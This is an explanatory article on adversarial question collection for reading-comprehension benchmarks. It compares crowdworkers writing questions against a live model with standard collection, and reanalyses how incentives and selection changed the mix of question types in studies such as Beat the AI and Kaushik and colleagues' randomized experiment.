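# How rewarding people for fooling a model changes the questions they write

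## What is adversarial question collection, and what is it compared with?

Adversarial question collection is a way of building tests for AI systems. People write questions while a live model, called the adversary model, tries to answer them, and they are rewarded, usually with money or the acceptance of their work, when it answers wrongly. Researchers developed the method mainly between 2017 and 2021, for reading comprehension and related language tasks. They usually compare it with standard collection, in which people write questions with no model present and no reward for difficulty. Either method can produce a benchmark, a shared set of questions on which researchers compare models, so differences in the questions people write can change what the benchmark measures.

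### Span questions and how to score them

Most of the evidence comes from one format. The writer and the model both see a short passage, and the answer to every question must be a continuous stretch of words from it, called a span. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) popularized the format with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One of its passages lists the main forms of precipitation as "drizzle, rain, sleet, snow, graupel and hail". One question names five of these and asks for the other, which is "graupel". Span answers are easy to mark, but Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021) point out in *QA Dataset Explosion* that the format leaves little room for questions about an author's intentions or about anything the text doesn't state.

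Researchers mark the answers with two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match gives credit only when the model's span is identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the model included:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

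Suppose the reference is "New York" and the model answers "New York City". Exact match is 0. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. If a model answers the precipitation question by highlighting the whole list, which is seven words counting "and", exact match is again 0 and recall is again 1, but precision is only 1/7, so F1 is 0.25.

### The collection loop

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, took the SQuAD procedure and put a model into it. Their loop runs as follows.

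1. A writer sees a passage from Wikipedia.
2. The writer types a question about it.
3. The writer highlights the shortest span that answers the question.
4. The model receives the passage and the question, without the highlighted answer, and returns a span of its own.
5. A program computes F1 between the two spans. Above 40% the model wins and the writer tries again. Below 40% the human wins.
6. Other people check the winning question by trying to answer it themselves.

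Bartolo and colleagues chose a 40% threshold after some trial runs, so that a harmless variant like "New York City" would still count as a win for the model. But when the reference is a single word, an answer of *n* words that includes it scores 2/(*n* + 1), so the model loses if it finds the right place in the passage but selects five or more words.

Without the last step, a nonsensical question or a wrongly highlighted answer would count as fooling any model. Bartolo and colleagues sent each question in their validation and test sets to at least three other workers and kept it if at least one of them gave a matching answer. Between 83% and 88% of the questions passed, depending on the adversary model. Bartolo and colleagues concede that the check also removes some valid questions that are hard for people.

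### What standard collection looks like

SQuAD is the classic example of standard collection. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote its questions. They earned an hourly wage and had about four minutes per paragraph to write up to five questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues encouraged them to ask hard questions in their own words, and disabled copy and paste. Collection still counts as standard when writers are pushed to make questions difficult, as long as nobody's pay or accepted work depends on a model's mistakes. Bartolo and colleagues note that SQuAD can be treated as a limiting case of their own loop, with an adversary so weak that it gets every question wrong and every question is accepted.

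Standard collections also differ among themselves. For *NewsQA*, Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed their question writers only the headline and summary points of a CNN article, hoping for questions that came from curiosity and didn't just rephrase a sentence. Other researchers have used questions that people had typed into Google instead of commissioning writers, but Rogers and colleagues warn that search queries in no way represent all the questions a person asks in a day. So there is no neutral baseline. A benchmark should match its target distribution, which is the mix of questions it is meant to test models on, and someone has to choose that mix.

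### Filtering afterwards

Adversarial filtering is easy to confuse with the loop, but in filtering, researchers collect the questions first and then remove the ones a chosen model answers correctly. For example, in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) gathered 7,787 multiple-choice science questions that examiners had written for schoolchildren, and ran two simple programs on them. One searched a large body of web text for a sentence stating the answer. The other measured how strongly the words of the question and of each option tend to occur together. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the "Challenge Set" of their benchmark, ARC.

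Filtering removed the question "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" because the web has many sentences about barometers and air pressure. It kept a question about which property of a mineral one can determine just by looking at it. The answer is luster, but the search found no sentence saying so, and "mineral" often appears with the wrong option "hardness".

The examiners who wrote these questions never saw either program, so filtering can cause only a selection effect, a change in the mix that comes from keeping some questions and dropping others. A live model can also cause a writing shift, a change in the questions people choose to write, whether or not those questions fool it.

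Researchers use the term "adversarial filtering" in different ways. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues introduced it in *SWAG* (2018) for a procedure that removes wrong answer options that baseline models detect easily, without changing the questions. In the follow-up, *HellaSwag* (2019), the program repeats the selection over many random splits of the data, so that the dataset stays hard however it is split, and people then remove "wrong" endings that look realistic. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, use the term for all adversarial collection methods, including those in which people write questions against a live model. Bartolo and colleagues reserve it for filtering as a separate stage. Their narrower usage is better for studying writers, because only a writer who sees the model's answers can adapt to them.

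### Choices within the method

Projects that use a live model differ in what they reward. Bartolo and colleagues accepted only questions that fooled the model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues paid a bonus for each question that fooled the model but also collected those that didn't. They also randomly assigned writers to work with or without a model, which makes theirs the most informative study of how the questions change.

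A second choice is whether the adversary stays fixed (static) or changes as the questions come in (dynamic). *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known dynamic version, built for a task called natural language inference. Writers received a passage and a target label, such as "definitely correct", and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each attempt they saw the probability the model gave to each label and could try again, with a limit of five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. After each round the researchers trained a stronger model on the collected data and used it in the next round. From the second round on, they trained several copies of the model and picked one at random as the opponent for each turn, so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single model.

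| Project | Feedback while writing | Gain from fooling the model | Questions kept | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (Rajpurkar and colleagues) | None | None | All | None |
| ARC Challenge Set (Clark and colleagues) | None | None | Those both programs missed | Two fixed programs, applied afterwards |
| Beat the AI (Bartolo and colleagues) | After each question | Acceptance | Only those that fooled the model | Static |
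| Randomized study (Kaushik and colleagues), model groups | After each question | Bonus | Fooling or not | Static |
| Adversarial NLI (Nie and colleagues) | After each attempt | Bonus, once verified | Test: only those that fooled the model. Training: others too | Dynamic |

### Why researchers took it up

According to Kaushik and colleagues, Richardson and co-workers proposed adversarial question collection as future work in 2013, and in 2017 a shared task called *Build It Break It* set teams of "builders", who trained models, against "breakers", who wrote examples to defeat those models. By 2019 several groups were collecting questions this way, including one that had players of the trivia game Quizbowl write them.

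One of the two worries behind the growth of adversarial question collection was that benchmarks were becoming too easy for new models. Nie and colleagues estimate that models took about 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on the image benchmark ImageNet. The language benchmark GLUE lasted about a year. Bowman and Dahl recount that when GLUE's organizers put together a harder successor in 2019, they had to leave out most of the tasks researchers submitted because Google's language model BERT already did as well on them as a majority vote of crowdworkers.

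The other worry was that some of the high scores came from shortcuts rather than understanding. Crowdworkers fall into patterns when they write questions, and models learn those patterns. If a passage contains only one date, a model can answer any "when" question by returning it, without understanding the rest. Jia and Liang had shown in 2017 that adding a single sentence to a passage could make question-answering models give wrong answers. Having people write questions against a live model seemed to address both problems. Writers earn nothing for a question the model can answer with a shortcut, and when a better model appears, researchers can use it to collect new questions.

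In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), from Facebook AI Research and several universities, proposed a web platform of the same name to replace fixed benchmarks. Writers saw the model's response at once and could look at which words had weighed most in it. Other people then verified the examples that fooled the model. The platform opened with four tasks: question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. For question answering, 33.7% of the examples both fooled the model and passed the human check. The plain fooling rate, the share of submitted questions that the adversary model answers wrongly, must be higher, because the check removes some of the successes. A year later, *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) extended the platform so that anyone could set up their own task with a short configuration file.

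Kiela and colleagues defended the adversarial design by arguing that a model's worst case matters more than its average case once people rely on it in critical systems. They acknowledged a real risk that such data would have an unnatural distribution, and advised combining adversarial questions with ordinary ones, preferably naturally occurring. Bowman and Dahl were more critical, arguing that selecting for one model's errors can leave out skills that the model has already mastered but the task still requires.

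### Three ways to sort a question

To measure changes in the mix of questions, researchers classify each one by its question word, the type of answer it expects, and the reasoning it requires. For example, Beat the AI includes the question "Who was elected earlier, Robert Watson or Bert Bolin?", based on a passage that gives 1997 for Watson and 1988 for Bolin. This is a *who* question that expects a person as its answer, and it requires a comparison because the reader has to find two dates and see which comes first. If the question began with "Which man" instead, only the first label would change.

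A program can count question words, and Rajpurkar and colleagues also sorted answers automatically. Identifying the reasoning a question needs takes human judgement, and people often disagree. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) defined types of knowledge and reasoning and had at least three people label each of 192 science questions. All the labelers agreed on the main kind of knowledge needed for 64 questions, but on the main kind of reasoning for only 27, which the researchers judged no better than chance. They disagreed partly because a question can need one step or two, depending on which facts the reader starts from.

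Different labeling schemes make it harder to say how much of SQuAD can be answered by matching words. Trischler and colleagues labeled 1,000 questions and put 39.8% under "word matching". Bartolo and colleagues labeled 100 and called 57% "explicit", meaning that the passage states the answer almost word for word. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 and found some difference in wording or syntax between question and passage in every one. The samples are small, but chance alone would rarely produce gaps this wide. The three teams used different standards for what counts as a match, and Trischler's team gave each question only its hardest label, while the other two allowed several.

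The same confusion can arise when comparing the two main studies of adversarial questions. Bartolo and colleagues found fewer numeric *answers* than in SQuAD, while Kaushik and colleagues reported more numerical *reasoning* among writers who faced BERT. Both can be true, because a question that requires numerical reasoning need not have a numeric answer. One question in Beat the AI asks which continent will supply nearly a third of the delegates to a conference, where the passage says "at least 30%". The reader needs arithmetic, but the answer is a place. Kaushik and colleagues also use "numerical reasoning" for the questions written against BERT and "numerical answers" for those written against their other model, ELECTRA, which leaves some doubt about which they counted.

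## Why would paying people to fool a model change the questions they write?

Kaushik and colleagues expect adversarial collection to change the mix of questions because bonuses reward workers for "quickly creating more questions that can fool the model". For example, a worker who notices that the model almost never gets a date wrong has a reason to stop writing questions whose answers are dates. The argument has four steps, and each depends on an assumption.

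1. Question types differ in how often they fool the model, or in how long they take to write. If they didn't, writers would have no reason to prefer one type to another.
2. Writers find out which types work. For this they need feedback, and enough successes to see a pattern.
3. Writers choose the types that earn them the most per minute. This assumes that they care about the money, and that the passage allows the type they want to write.
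4. Researchers keep only the questions that fooled the model. Some projects keep the others too.

Discarding the failures causes a selection effect even when no writer adapts.

### What selection does on its own

Let *q(t)* be the share of written questions that belong to type *t*, and *f(t)* the fooling rate for that type. Among the questions that researchers keep, the share of type *t* is

*k(t)* = *q(t)* *f(t)* / Σ *q(s)* *f(s)*

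where the sum runs over all types *s*. The denominator is the fooling rate for the whole collection, so a type gains share if it fools the model more often than the average question does.

In an invented example, writers produce 800 date questions and 200 numerical ones. The model misses 10% of the date questions and 40% of the numerical ones, so 80 of each fool it. Researchers who keep only those questions get an even mix, though the writers haven't changed what they write. If the writers then notice that numerical questions fool the model more often and switch to 600 date questions and 400 numerical ones, 60 date questions and 160 numerical ones fool it. The kept questions are then about 27% date and 73% numerical.

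The overall fooling rate also rises in this example, from 16% to 22%, even though the writers haven't become better at writing either type of question. So a rising fooling rate doesn't prove that people are writing harder questions of any given type.

Someone who sees only the kept questions can't separate the writing shift from the selection effect. A 50/50 mix could come from writers who never adapted, as above, or from writers who wrote equal numbers of both types for a model that misses both equally often. Researchers also need the questions that failed to fool the model, which Kaushik and colleagues kept and Bartolo and colleagues did not.

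When writers can retry, *q(t)* has to count every attempt. A writer in *Beat the AI* who sticks to date questions needs ten attempts per success on average, but the date question still gets into the dataset. If every writer kept trying the same type of question until one succeeded, the mix of types in the dataset would match the mix they set out to write. Selection therefore changes the mix only to the extent that writers switch types after a failure.

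### What a question type is worth to the writer

In the randomized study, Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.75 for a task of five questions. Workers in the pilot studies had needed two to three minutes for this, and the researchers set the rate to come to $15 an hour. Workers who faced a model earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it, so five successes doubled their pay. A question was thus worth 15 cents if it failed and 30 cents if it succeeded. If a question of type *t* takes *m(t)* minutes to write, the expected pay per minute is

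$0.15 × (1 + *f(t)*) / *m(t)*

With the invented fooling rates above, a date question earns 16.5 cents on average and a numerical question earns 21 cents. Numerical questions therefore pay more per minute only if they take less than 27% longer to write. If a date question takes 30 seconds, a numerical one must take less than about 38 seconds. A worker who needs longer than that, and who cares only about the money, should keep writing date questions.

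For *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues paid workers $2.00 per task to write up to five questions that beat the model. Workers wrote against three models, which were, from weakest to strongest, BiDAF, an older reading-comprehension model; BERT; and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. The hourly pay and number of attempts in the table are calculated from their figures.

| Adversary model | Mean time per task | Pay per hour | Fooling rate | Attempts per success |
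|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 552 seconds | $13.05 | 59.4% | 1.7 |
| BERT | 722 seconds | $9.97 | 47.1% | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa | 686 seconds | $10.49 | 44.0% | 2.3 |

Failed attempts earned nothing here. A writer needs 1/*f(t)* attempts per success on average, which takes *m(t)*/*f(t)* minutes. With the invented rates, numerical questions take less time per success than date questions if writing one takes less than four times as long. Workers could also save time by writing fewer winning questions, since Bartolo and colleagues asked for at least three where possible but accepted fewer.

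The rule for what counts as finished work may matter more than the size of the payment. Writers have a strong reason to change the types of questions they write if only questions that fool the model are accepted, but only a mild one if fooling it earns a bonus on top of base pay. On this reasoning, question types should shift more in *Beat the AI* than in the randomized study. But the two projects also used different passages, models and instructions, so comparing their results wouldn't settle whether the rule made the difference.

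When successes are rare, both the incentive and the feedback become weaker. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to standard or adversarial collection, among other conditions. The adversarial group tried to fool a strengthened version of ELECTRA. Base pay was equal, but this group also earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model and passed a human check. Only 1.86% of its questions met both criteria, compared with 0.63% of the standard group's. The adversarial writers took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, compared with 57.2 seconds for the standard writers. The researchers estimated that each checked success took 81 minutes of work in the adversarial group and more than three hours in the standard group.

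The adversarial writers tripled the success rate while spending about 8% more time per question. They seem unlikely to have learned how from the feedback, because successes were so rare. At a success rate of 1.86%, a writer has a 39% chance of writing 50 questions without one success that holds up when checked. Writers must have seen a somewhat higher rate on the screen, because some apparent successes later failed the check. Even so, the tripling may have come more from the instructions and the writers' first guesses than from any pattern they discovered.

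Other projects gave writers much more to learn from. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), which collected questions about images, reports that writers needed about five tries and four minutes to fool the model once, or about 15 successes an hour. In the randomized study, 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions, about 200 each, which gave them many chances to learn if the fooling rate was not too low.

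### How two teams chose their questions

In 2022, the First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection ran a contest in which each team wrote 100 span questions on the Dynabench platform. All teams faced the same fixed model, and the team with the highest fooling rate after human checks won. Two teams published accounts of how they worked. Their members had backgrounds in fields such as linguistics and computer science and competed for a ranking, so these accounts are a poor guide to how quickly a crowdworker adapts. But they describe choices that we can only infer from crowdworkers' data.

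Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, came first with a fooling rate of 62%, before the organizers had checked the results. They searched deliberately for the kinds of question that fool the model, which writers would find by trial and error if the incentive argument is right. They listed features of language and reasoning that they expected the model to handle badly, and divided the list among themselves. For each feature they wrote a small sample of questions, measured how often these fooled the model, and noted how often a passage allowed such a question. In the contest they concentrated on the features that had done best.

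In these trials, the model did better than the team expected on most question types, and only a few strategies reliably fooled it more than half the time. "Garden path" questions, whose grammar misleads the reader until the last words, worked with many kinds of passages, but the model often answered them correctly. Questions that required reasoning about time fooled the model very often but needed a passage with several dates and events. In one such passage, the Opry, a live radio show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked which venue hosted it on June 13, 1935. The model answered the Dixie Tabernacle, apparently because the day and month matched.

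One of the most useful strategies was to use a distractor, a wrong name or number of the right kind that the question's wording seems to point to. Distractors often worked, and many passages contained one. So the value of a question type depends on how many passages allow it, as well as on its fooling rate and writing time. Writers can also choose their passages. Both teams skipped passages that looked unpromising, and Kovatchev and colleagues wrote several questions on promising ones. When writers can do this, the mix of questions changes partly because the mix of passages does. Kaushik and colleagues limited this problem by showing all groups the same passages and asking for five questions on each.

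The other team, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), found the work slow. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, they report almost 26 minutes per success when one person worked alone, and 46 minutes of combined working time when two worked together. The model handled dates and names well. Questions with long answers fooled it more often, especially those that asked both "what" and "why". The team kept a list of strategies that worked, and suggests that future platforms store such lists with their success rates. That would save writers time, but it would also speed up the shift in the questions they write, because everyone could move to the most successful types without discovering them first.

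Some of what Romero Diaz and colleagues learned was about the scoring rule. Dynabench used the same 40% threshold as *Beat the AI*, so a model that returns only part of the reference answer loses only if the reference is more than four times as long. The team once asked for the "full location" of a TV show's plot and highlighted a phrase about a mysterious island somewhere in the South Pacific Ocean. The model answered "South Pacific Ocean", which leaves out the island but scores 60%, enough for a win. The team counted ten questions out of 100 where the platform marked a wrong answer as right, mainly because of this score. They responded by asking for full answers, since the model tended to give short ones. Part of a shift towards long answers may therefore reflect the scoring rule more than what the model can't understand.

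The team also admits that many of its successful questions were unnatural. One of them, 29 words long, begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". Kovatchev and colleagues accept that their questions are unusual too, but argue that people do use language in surprising ways and that someone who can't see the passage might well ask such questions.

The two teams disagree about how well distractors work. Romero Diaz and colleagues found that the model usually picked the right name even when the paragraph contained several others, whereas Kovatchev and colleagues relied on distractors for many of their successes. Kovatchev's team adds that distractors worked best when the right answer was a minor figure in a passage with many names, so the teams may have used them differently. But both teams had the same model and the same goal and still reached different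 conclusions about what to ask, so the mix of questions in an adversarial dataset depends on who writes them as well as on the model's weaknesses.

### Shortcuts and instructions without a model

People also fall into patterns when there is no model to beat. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, asked 73 crowdworkers to write challenging multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages. They looked for signs of mental shortcuts, such as spending little time, copying text from the passage, or reusing the same words across questions. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles that test whether people think past their first intuition. These workers' questions more often needed only word matching and less often needed reasoning across several sentences. They were also easier for models that saw only part of the input, such as the options without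 the passage.

Telling people to write hard questions doesn't stop them from saving effort. Malaviya and colleagues point out that a worker who keeps reusing a construction may be disengaged, or may have found one that works well. Reuse saves time even without a model, but when fooling a model earns a bonus, reusing a construction that has just fooled it also earns money. The incentive argument therefore assumes only that writers want to finish quickly, not that they are unusually greedy or cunning.

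The examples in the instructions can also skew the kinds of questions people write. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the instructions for 14 language benchmarks and looked for the most common word pattern among the example questions in each. On average, 73% of a benchmark's examples followed its dominant pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions workers then wrote.

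For two of these benchmarks, DROP and Quoref, writers could submit only questions that a model had answered wrongly. DROP tests numerical reasoning. Seven of the ten examples in its instructions asked "how many" field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns, and 62.5% of the collected questions did the same. Quoref tests whether a reader can work out whom or what a word refers to. Four of its 11 examples asked for a name, in forms such as "What is the full name", and so did 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions.

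The examples in DROP's instructions may have prompted its writers' questions about counting touchdowns. An analyst who hadn't seen the instructions might conclude instead that the writers had discovered a weakness in the adversary. To test the influence of examples directly, Parmar and colleagues compared questions collected with and without them for Quoref and for MC-TACO, a benchmark about time. The dominant pattern was much rarer without examples. But the examples don't fully explain the pattern in Quoref, because it was more common in the data than in the instructions. The adversary may have contributed to this increase, but so may the workers' own habits, since the same increase occurred in four of the other benchmarks.

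### Telling instructions, beliefs and learning apart

Adversarial questions can thus differ from standard ones for at least three reasons. Writers may follow an instruction to ask hard questions. They may act on beliefs about what computers find difficult, whether or not those beliefs are true of the model they are trying to fool. Or they may learn from the feedback, as the incentive argument assumes. All three can produce the same final counts, but the process of writing the questions should look different in each case.

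| Cause | A writer's first questions | Later questions | With a different adversary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Already different from standard ones | Little further change | Same difference |
| Beliefs about models | Already different | Difference shrinks where feedback contradicts the belief | Same difference at first |
| Learning from feedback | Close to standard ones | Difference grows | Difference follows the model's weaknesses |

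In *Beat the AI*, the possible causes are hard to separate. The on-screen instructions described the AI as "quite smart", asked workers to avoid words from the passage, and advised them to "Ask hard questions to stand a chance". If their questions share fewer words with the passage than SQuAD's do, these instructions alone could explain the difference. All workers also had to complete a practice task against BiDAF before joining the project, so those who later faced BERT or RoBERTa may have kept ideas they formed about a weaker model.

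The randomized study is a cleaner comparison than *Models in the Loop*, because Kaushik and colleagues gave all groups similar instructions with minimal changes. In *Models in the Loop*, the adversarial group saw a different title and different instructions as well as a model and a bonus, so its higher success rate can't be credited to any one of these. Some writers in the randomized study still ignored the instructions. One asked for the number "one digit less than the largest number in the passage", although the instructions ruled out questions about the passage's structure. The human check removed most such questions, but they suggest that a reward can lead people to ignore instructions, although Kaushik and colleagues mention only a small number of workers who did this.

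Some evidence also suggests that even specialists' beliefs about models are unreliable. The three members of Romero Diaz's team each rated how confident they were that the model would fail on each of their 100 questions. Their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately, so at least some of them must often have been wrong. Kovatchev's team had to drop much of its original list after trying it out. A crowdworker who never runs such trials could keep writing questions that seem hard for a computer long after the model has started answering them.

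The most direct test would be to track the mix of question types through each worker's session and see whether the gap between the adversarial and standard groups widens. None of the studies discussed here reports this. Kaushik and colleagues pool all the questions in each group, without separating a worker's earlier questions from later ones.

The closest evidence is a small set of numbers from Romero Diaz and colleagues. In sessions with one annotator, the fooling rate rose from 0 to 44%, then 50%, then 61%. That is consistent with learning, but it covers only 43 questions. When two people worked together, the rate stayed between 57% and 62%, though the pairs changed from session to session. A rising fooling rate could also mean either that the annotator moved to better question types or improved within the same types.

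A larger project on hate speech has a similar limitation. *Learning from the Worst* (2020) reports that some types of hate tricked the model more often than others, and that annotators became more skilled and entered more adversarial content over successive rounds. But the model also changed between rounds, and its error rate fell. Annotators had no advice about the model's weaknesses in the first round, so any advice they received later would make it hard to separate what they were told from what they learned through practice.

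The comparison needs a standard group because a widening gap could come from practice or tiredness instead of feedback. Malaviya and colleagues found no significant tendency for workers without a model to take more shortcuts as they wrote more questions, which is somewhat reassuring. However, they had asked each worker to write no more than 32 questions, and their check left out the reuse of words across questions, the habit most relevant to a writing shift.

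Researchers could test more precisely whether workers learn from feedback by comparing what the same worker writes after a success and after a failure. If feedback drives the shift, a worker should be more likely to write another numerical question when the last one fooled the model. The two questions would have to be about consecutive passages, because a passage full of numbers lends itself to several numerical questions whether or not the first one succeeds.

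Even a clear result of this kind would not show how much the money matters. The workshop teams competed for a ranking and still searched hard for the types that worked, so feedback and a goal can be enough for motivated people. To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would have to show the model's answers to two groups of crowdworkers and offer the bonus to only one. Kaushik and colleagues name the incentive structure as a question for future work.

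## What did the randomized experiment on question writing find?

In the randomized study by Kaushik and colleagues, people who tried to fool a live model wrote fewer "who" and "when" questions and more "what" questions than people who wrote without a model. Each difference was only a few percentage points, but the differences were larger among the questions that fooled the model. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether adversarial questions make better training data, and their comparison of question types used fairly small samples.

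### How the experiment worked

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which produced about 50,000 questions per group.

This design avoids two problems with comparing existing datasets, such as *Beat the AI* and SQuAD. Every group saw the same passages, so the passages can't explain a difference between the groups. The writers' prior habits and skills are also an unlikely explanation, because the experiment randomly assigned who faced a model. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 250 people, so random assignment should balance most of these traits.

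Because the researchers also kept the questions that the models answered correctly, one can look separately at the writing shift and the selection effect.

### Three matched sets for each model

For each adversary model, Kaushik and colleagues built three sets of questions:

- The **fooled** set contains questions that the model answered wrongly.
- The **random** set contains questions drawn from everything people wrote against that model, whether or not they fooled it.
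- The **standard** set contains questions from the group that had no model.

The three sets match passage by passage. If two of the five questions that someone wrote against BERT about a passage fooled the model, those two go into the fooled set. The random set gets two of the same five, and the standard set gets two questions that someone wrote about the passage with no model. All three sets therefore have the same size and cover the same passages in the same proportions.

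The counts below come from the development sets, the data researchers set aside to check models during training. Each set has 1,130 questions for BERT and 1,456 for ELECTRA.

| Adversary and question type | Standard | Random | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "what" | 416 (36.8%) | 492 (43.5%) | 587 (51.9%) |
| BERT, "when" | 148 (13.1%) | 103 (9.1%) | 50 (4.4%) |
| BERT, "who" | 220 (19.5%) | 182 (16.1%) | 159 (14.1%) |
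| ELECTRA, "what" | 542 (37.2%) | 619 (42.5%) | 641 (44.0%) |
| ELECTRA, dates | 223 (15.3%) | 157 (10.8%) | 86 (5.9%) |

The change from the standard set to the random set mainly reflects the writing shift, because neither set leaves out questions that failed to fool the model. The change from the random set to the fooled set reflects the selection effect. For BERT, the share of "what" questions rises by 15 points from standard to fooled, with a little under half of the rise occurring between standard and random. For ELECTRA, the share rises by 7 points, mostly between standard and random. The share of date questions falls by about the same amount at each step.

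Facing BERT cut people's use of "when" by less than a third, as measured in the random set. Comparing only the fooled and standard sets would overstate this effect, because the drop there was two thirds. Much of the additional drop happened because BERT answered most "when" questions correctly, which kept them out of the fooled set.

Some of the change in question words could be rewording, since a writer can ask "In what year did the war end?" instead of "When did the war end?" without changing the answer. But rewording can't account for the whole increase in "what" questions. Between the standard and random sets for BERT, "what" questions rise by 76, while "when" questions fall by only 45. The fall in date questions among ELECTRA's writers also suggests that people really did ask for dates less often.

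People who faced a model wrote mostly the same kinds of questions as everyone else, in somewhat different proportions. "What" is the most common question word in both the adversarial and the standard sets. In the standard set for BERT, it is almost twice as common as "who" and nearly three times as common as "when". Later papers have sometimes overstated the difference. Romero Diaz and colleagues, for example, summarize the study as finding that "what" and "how" questions dominate in adversarial data, as opposed to "who" and "when" questions in standard data.

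### How precise are these differences?

With samples of this size, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The next table gives each change in percentage points, with a rough 95% interval calculated from the counts. If an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no change.

| Adversary and question type | Standard to random | Random to fooled |
|---|---|---|
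| BERT, "what" | +6.7 (2.7 to 10.8) | +8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) |
| BERT, "when" | −4.0 (−6.6 to −1.4) | −4.7 (−6.8 to −2.6) |
| BERT, "who" | −3.4 (−6.5 to −0.2) | −2.0 (−5.0 to +0.9) |
| ELECTRA, "what" | +5.3 (1.7 to 8.8) | +1.5 (−2.1 to +5.1) |
| ELECTRA, dates | −4.5 (−7.0 to −2.1) | −4.9 (−6.9 to −2.9) |

These intervals treat every question as independent, which is too optimistic. Kaushik and colleagues randomized people, not questions, and one person's questions tend to resemble each other. Suppose 250 people contributed equally to the 1,130 questions in a set, and the correlation between two questions by the same person was 0.1. The intervals would then be about 17% wider, and the one for the fall in "who" questions would include zero. They would be wider still if a few people wrote much of the set. However, matching the passages removes some noise, which would narrow the intervals, and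 the calculation ignores this.

The decreases in "when" and date questions and the increase in "what" questions are better supported. These changes are also in the same direction for both adversaries, although the two comparisons aren't fully independent because both use questions from the same no-model group.

### The random sets aren't quite random

The matching also causes some of the selection effect to be counted as part of the apparent writing shift. Each passage contributes to the sets in proportion to the number of its questions that fooled the model, so a passage with four such questions supplies four questions to the random set, and a passage with none supplies none. Questions that fooled the model are therefore more common in the random set than among all the questions people wrote.

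One can estimate how much. Choosing a question for the random set amounts to taking a question that fooled the model and then drawing one of the five questions on its passage. One time in five, the draw returns the same question. Otherwise it returns one of the other four. If success on one question says nothing about the other questions on that passage, those four are typical of what people wrote against the model. On average, then,

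random share = 1/5 × fooled share + 4/5 × typical share

Rearranging this gives

typical share = random share − 1/4 × (fooled share − random share)

So under this assumption, the change from standard to random overstates a writing shift by a quarter of the change from random to fooled, whatever the overall fooling rate. The corrected estimates are:

| Adversary and question type | Apparent writing shift | Corrected writing shift |
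|---|---|---|
| BERT, "what" | +6.7 | +4.6 |
| BERT, "when" | −4.0 | −2.8 |
| BERT, "who" | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| ELECTRA, "what" | +5.3 | +4.9 |
| ELECTRA, dates | −4.5 | −3.3 |

After the correction, all the shifts keep their direction, but the evidence for BERT is weaker. BERT's changes in "what" and "when" are about as large as their margins of error, and its change in "who" is smaller than its margin. Both ELECTRA shifts still exceed their margins. Selection accounts for about two thirds of the total increase in BERT's "what" questions, up from a little over half before the correction.

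The true correction may be larger. With 50,000 questions on 10,000 passages, and tasks of five questions each, most passages in a group probably went to a single writer. A writer who fools the model once may be better than average at fooling it, or may repeat the trick on the same passage. The other four questions would then include more successes than usual, and the random set would overrepresent successes even more. Passages that make a particular type of question easy to write matter less, because the standard set contains the same passages in the same proportions.

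Counting question words in all 150,000 questions would avoid this problem and greatly shrink the margins of error. The data are public and a program could do the count in minutes, but no published reanalysis appears to have done so.

### Did writers move towards what fooled the model?

Kaushik and colleagues argue that the incentive caused the changes because workers learned which questions fooled the model and wrote more of them. They inferred this from the mix of questions and did not report how accurately the models answered each type. But the counts give an estimate of how often each type fooled the model, relative to the average question. The estimate is the type's share of the questions that fooled the model, divided by its share of all the questions people wrote against the model.

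Based on the corrected shares, "when" questions fooled BERT a bit less than half as often as the average question, and date questions fooled ELECTRA about half as often. "What" questions fooled BERT about 25% more often than average. So people moved away from types that worked less often and, with BERT, towards one that worked more often. This fits the researchers' explanation, but people would have done the same if they had just guessed, correctly, that computers are good at finding dates. The explanation fits "what" questions less well for ELECTRA, because they fooled it only about 4% more often than average, yet their share rose by roughly as much as it did with BERT.

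The explanation fits numerical questions less well. Kaushik and colleagues counted how many of 100 questions from each set required numerical reasoning.

| Adversary | Standard | Random | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 18 | 11 |
| ELECTRA | 10 | 9 | 8 |

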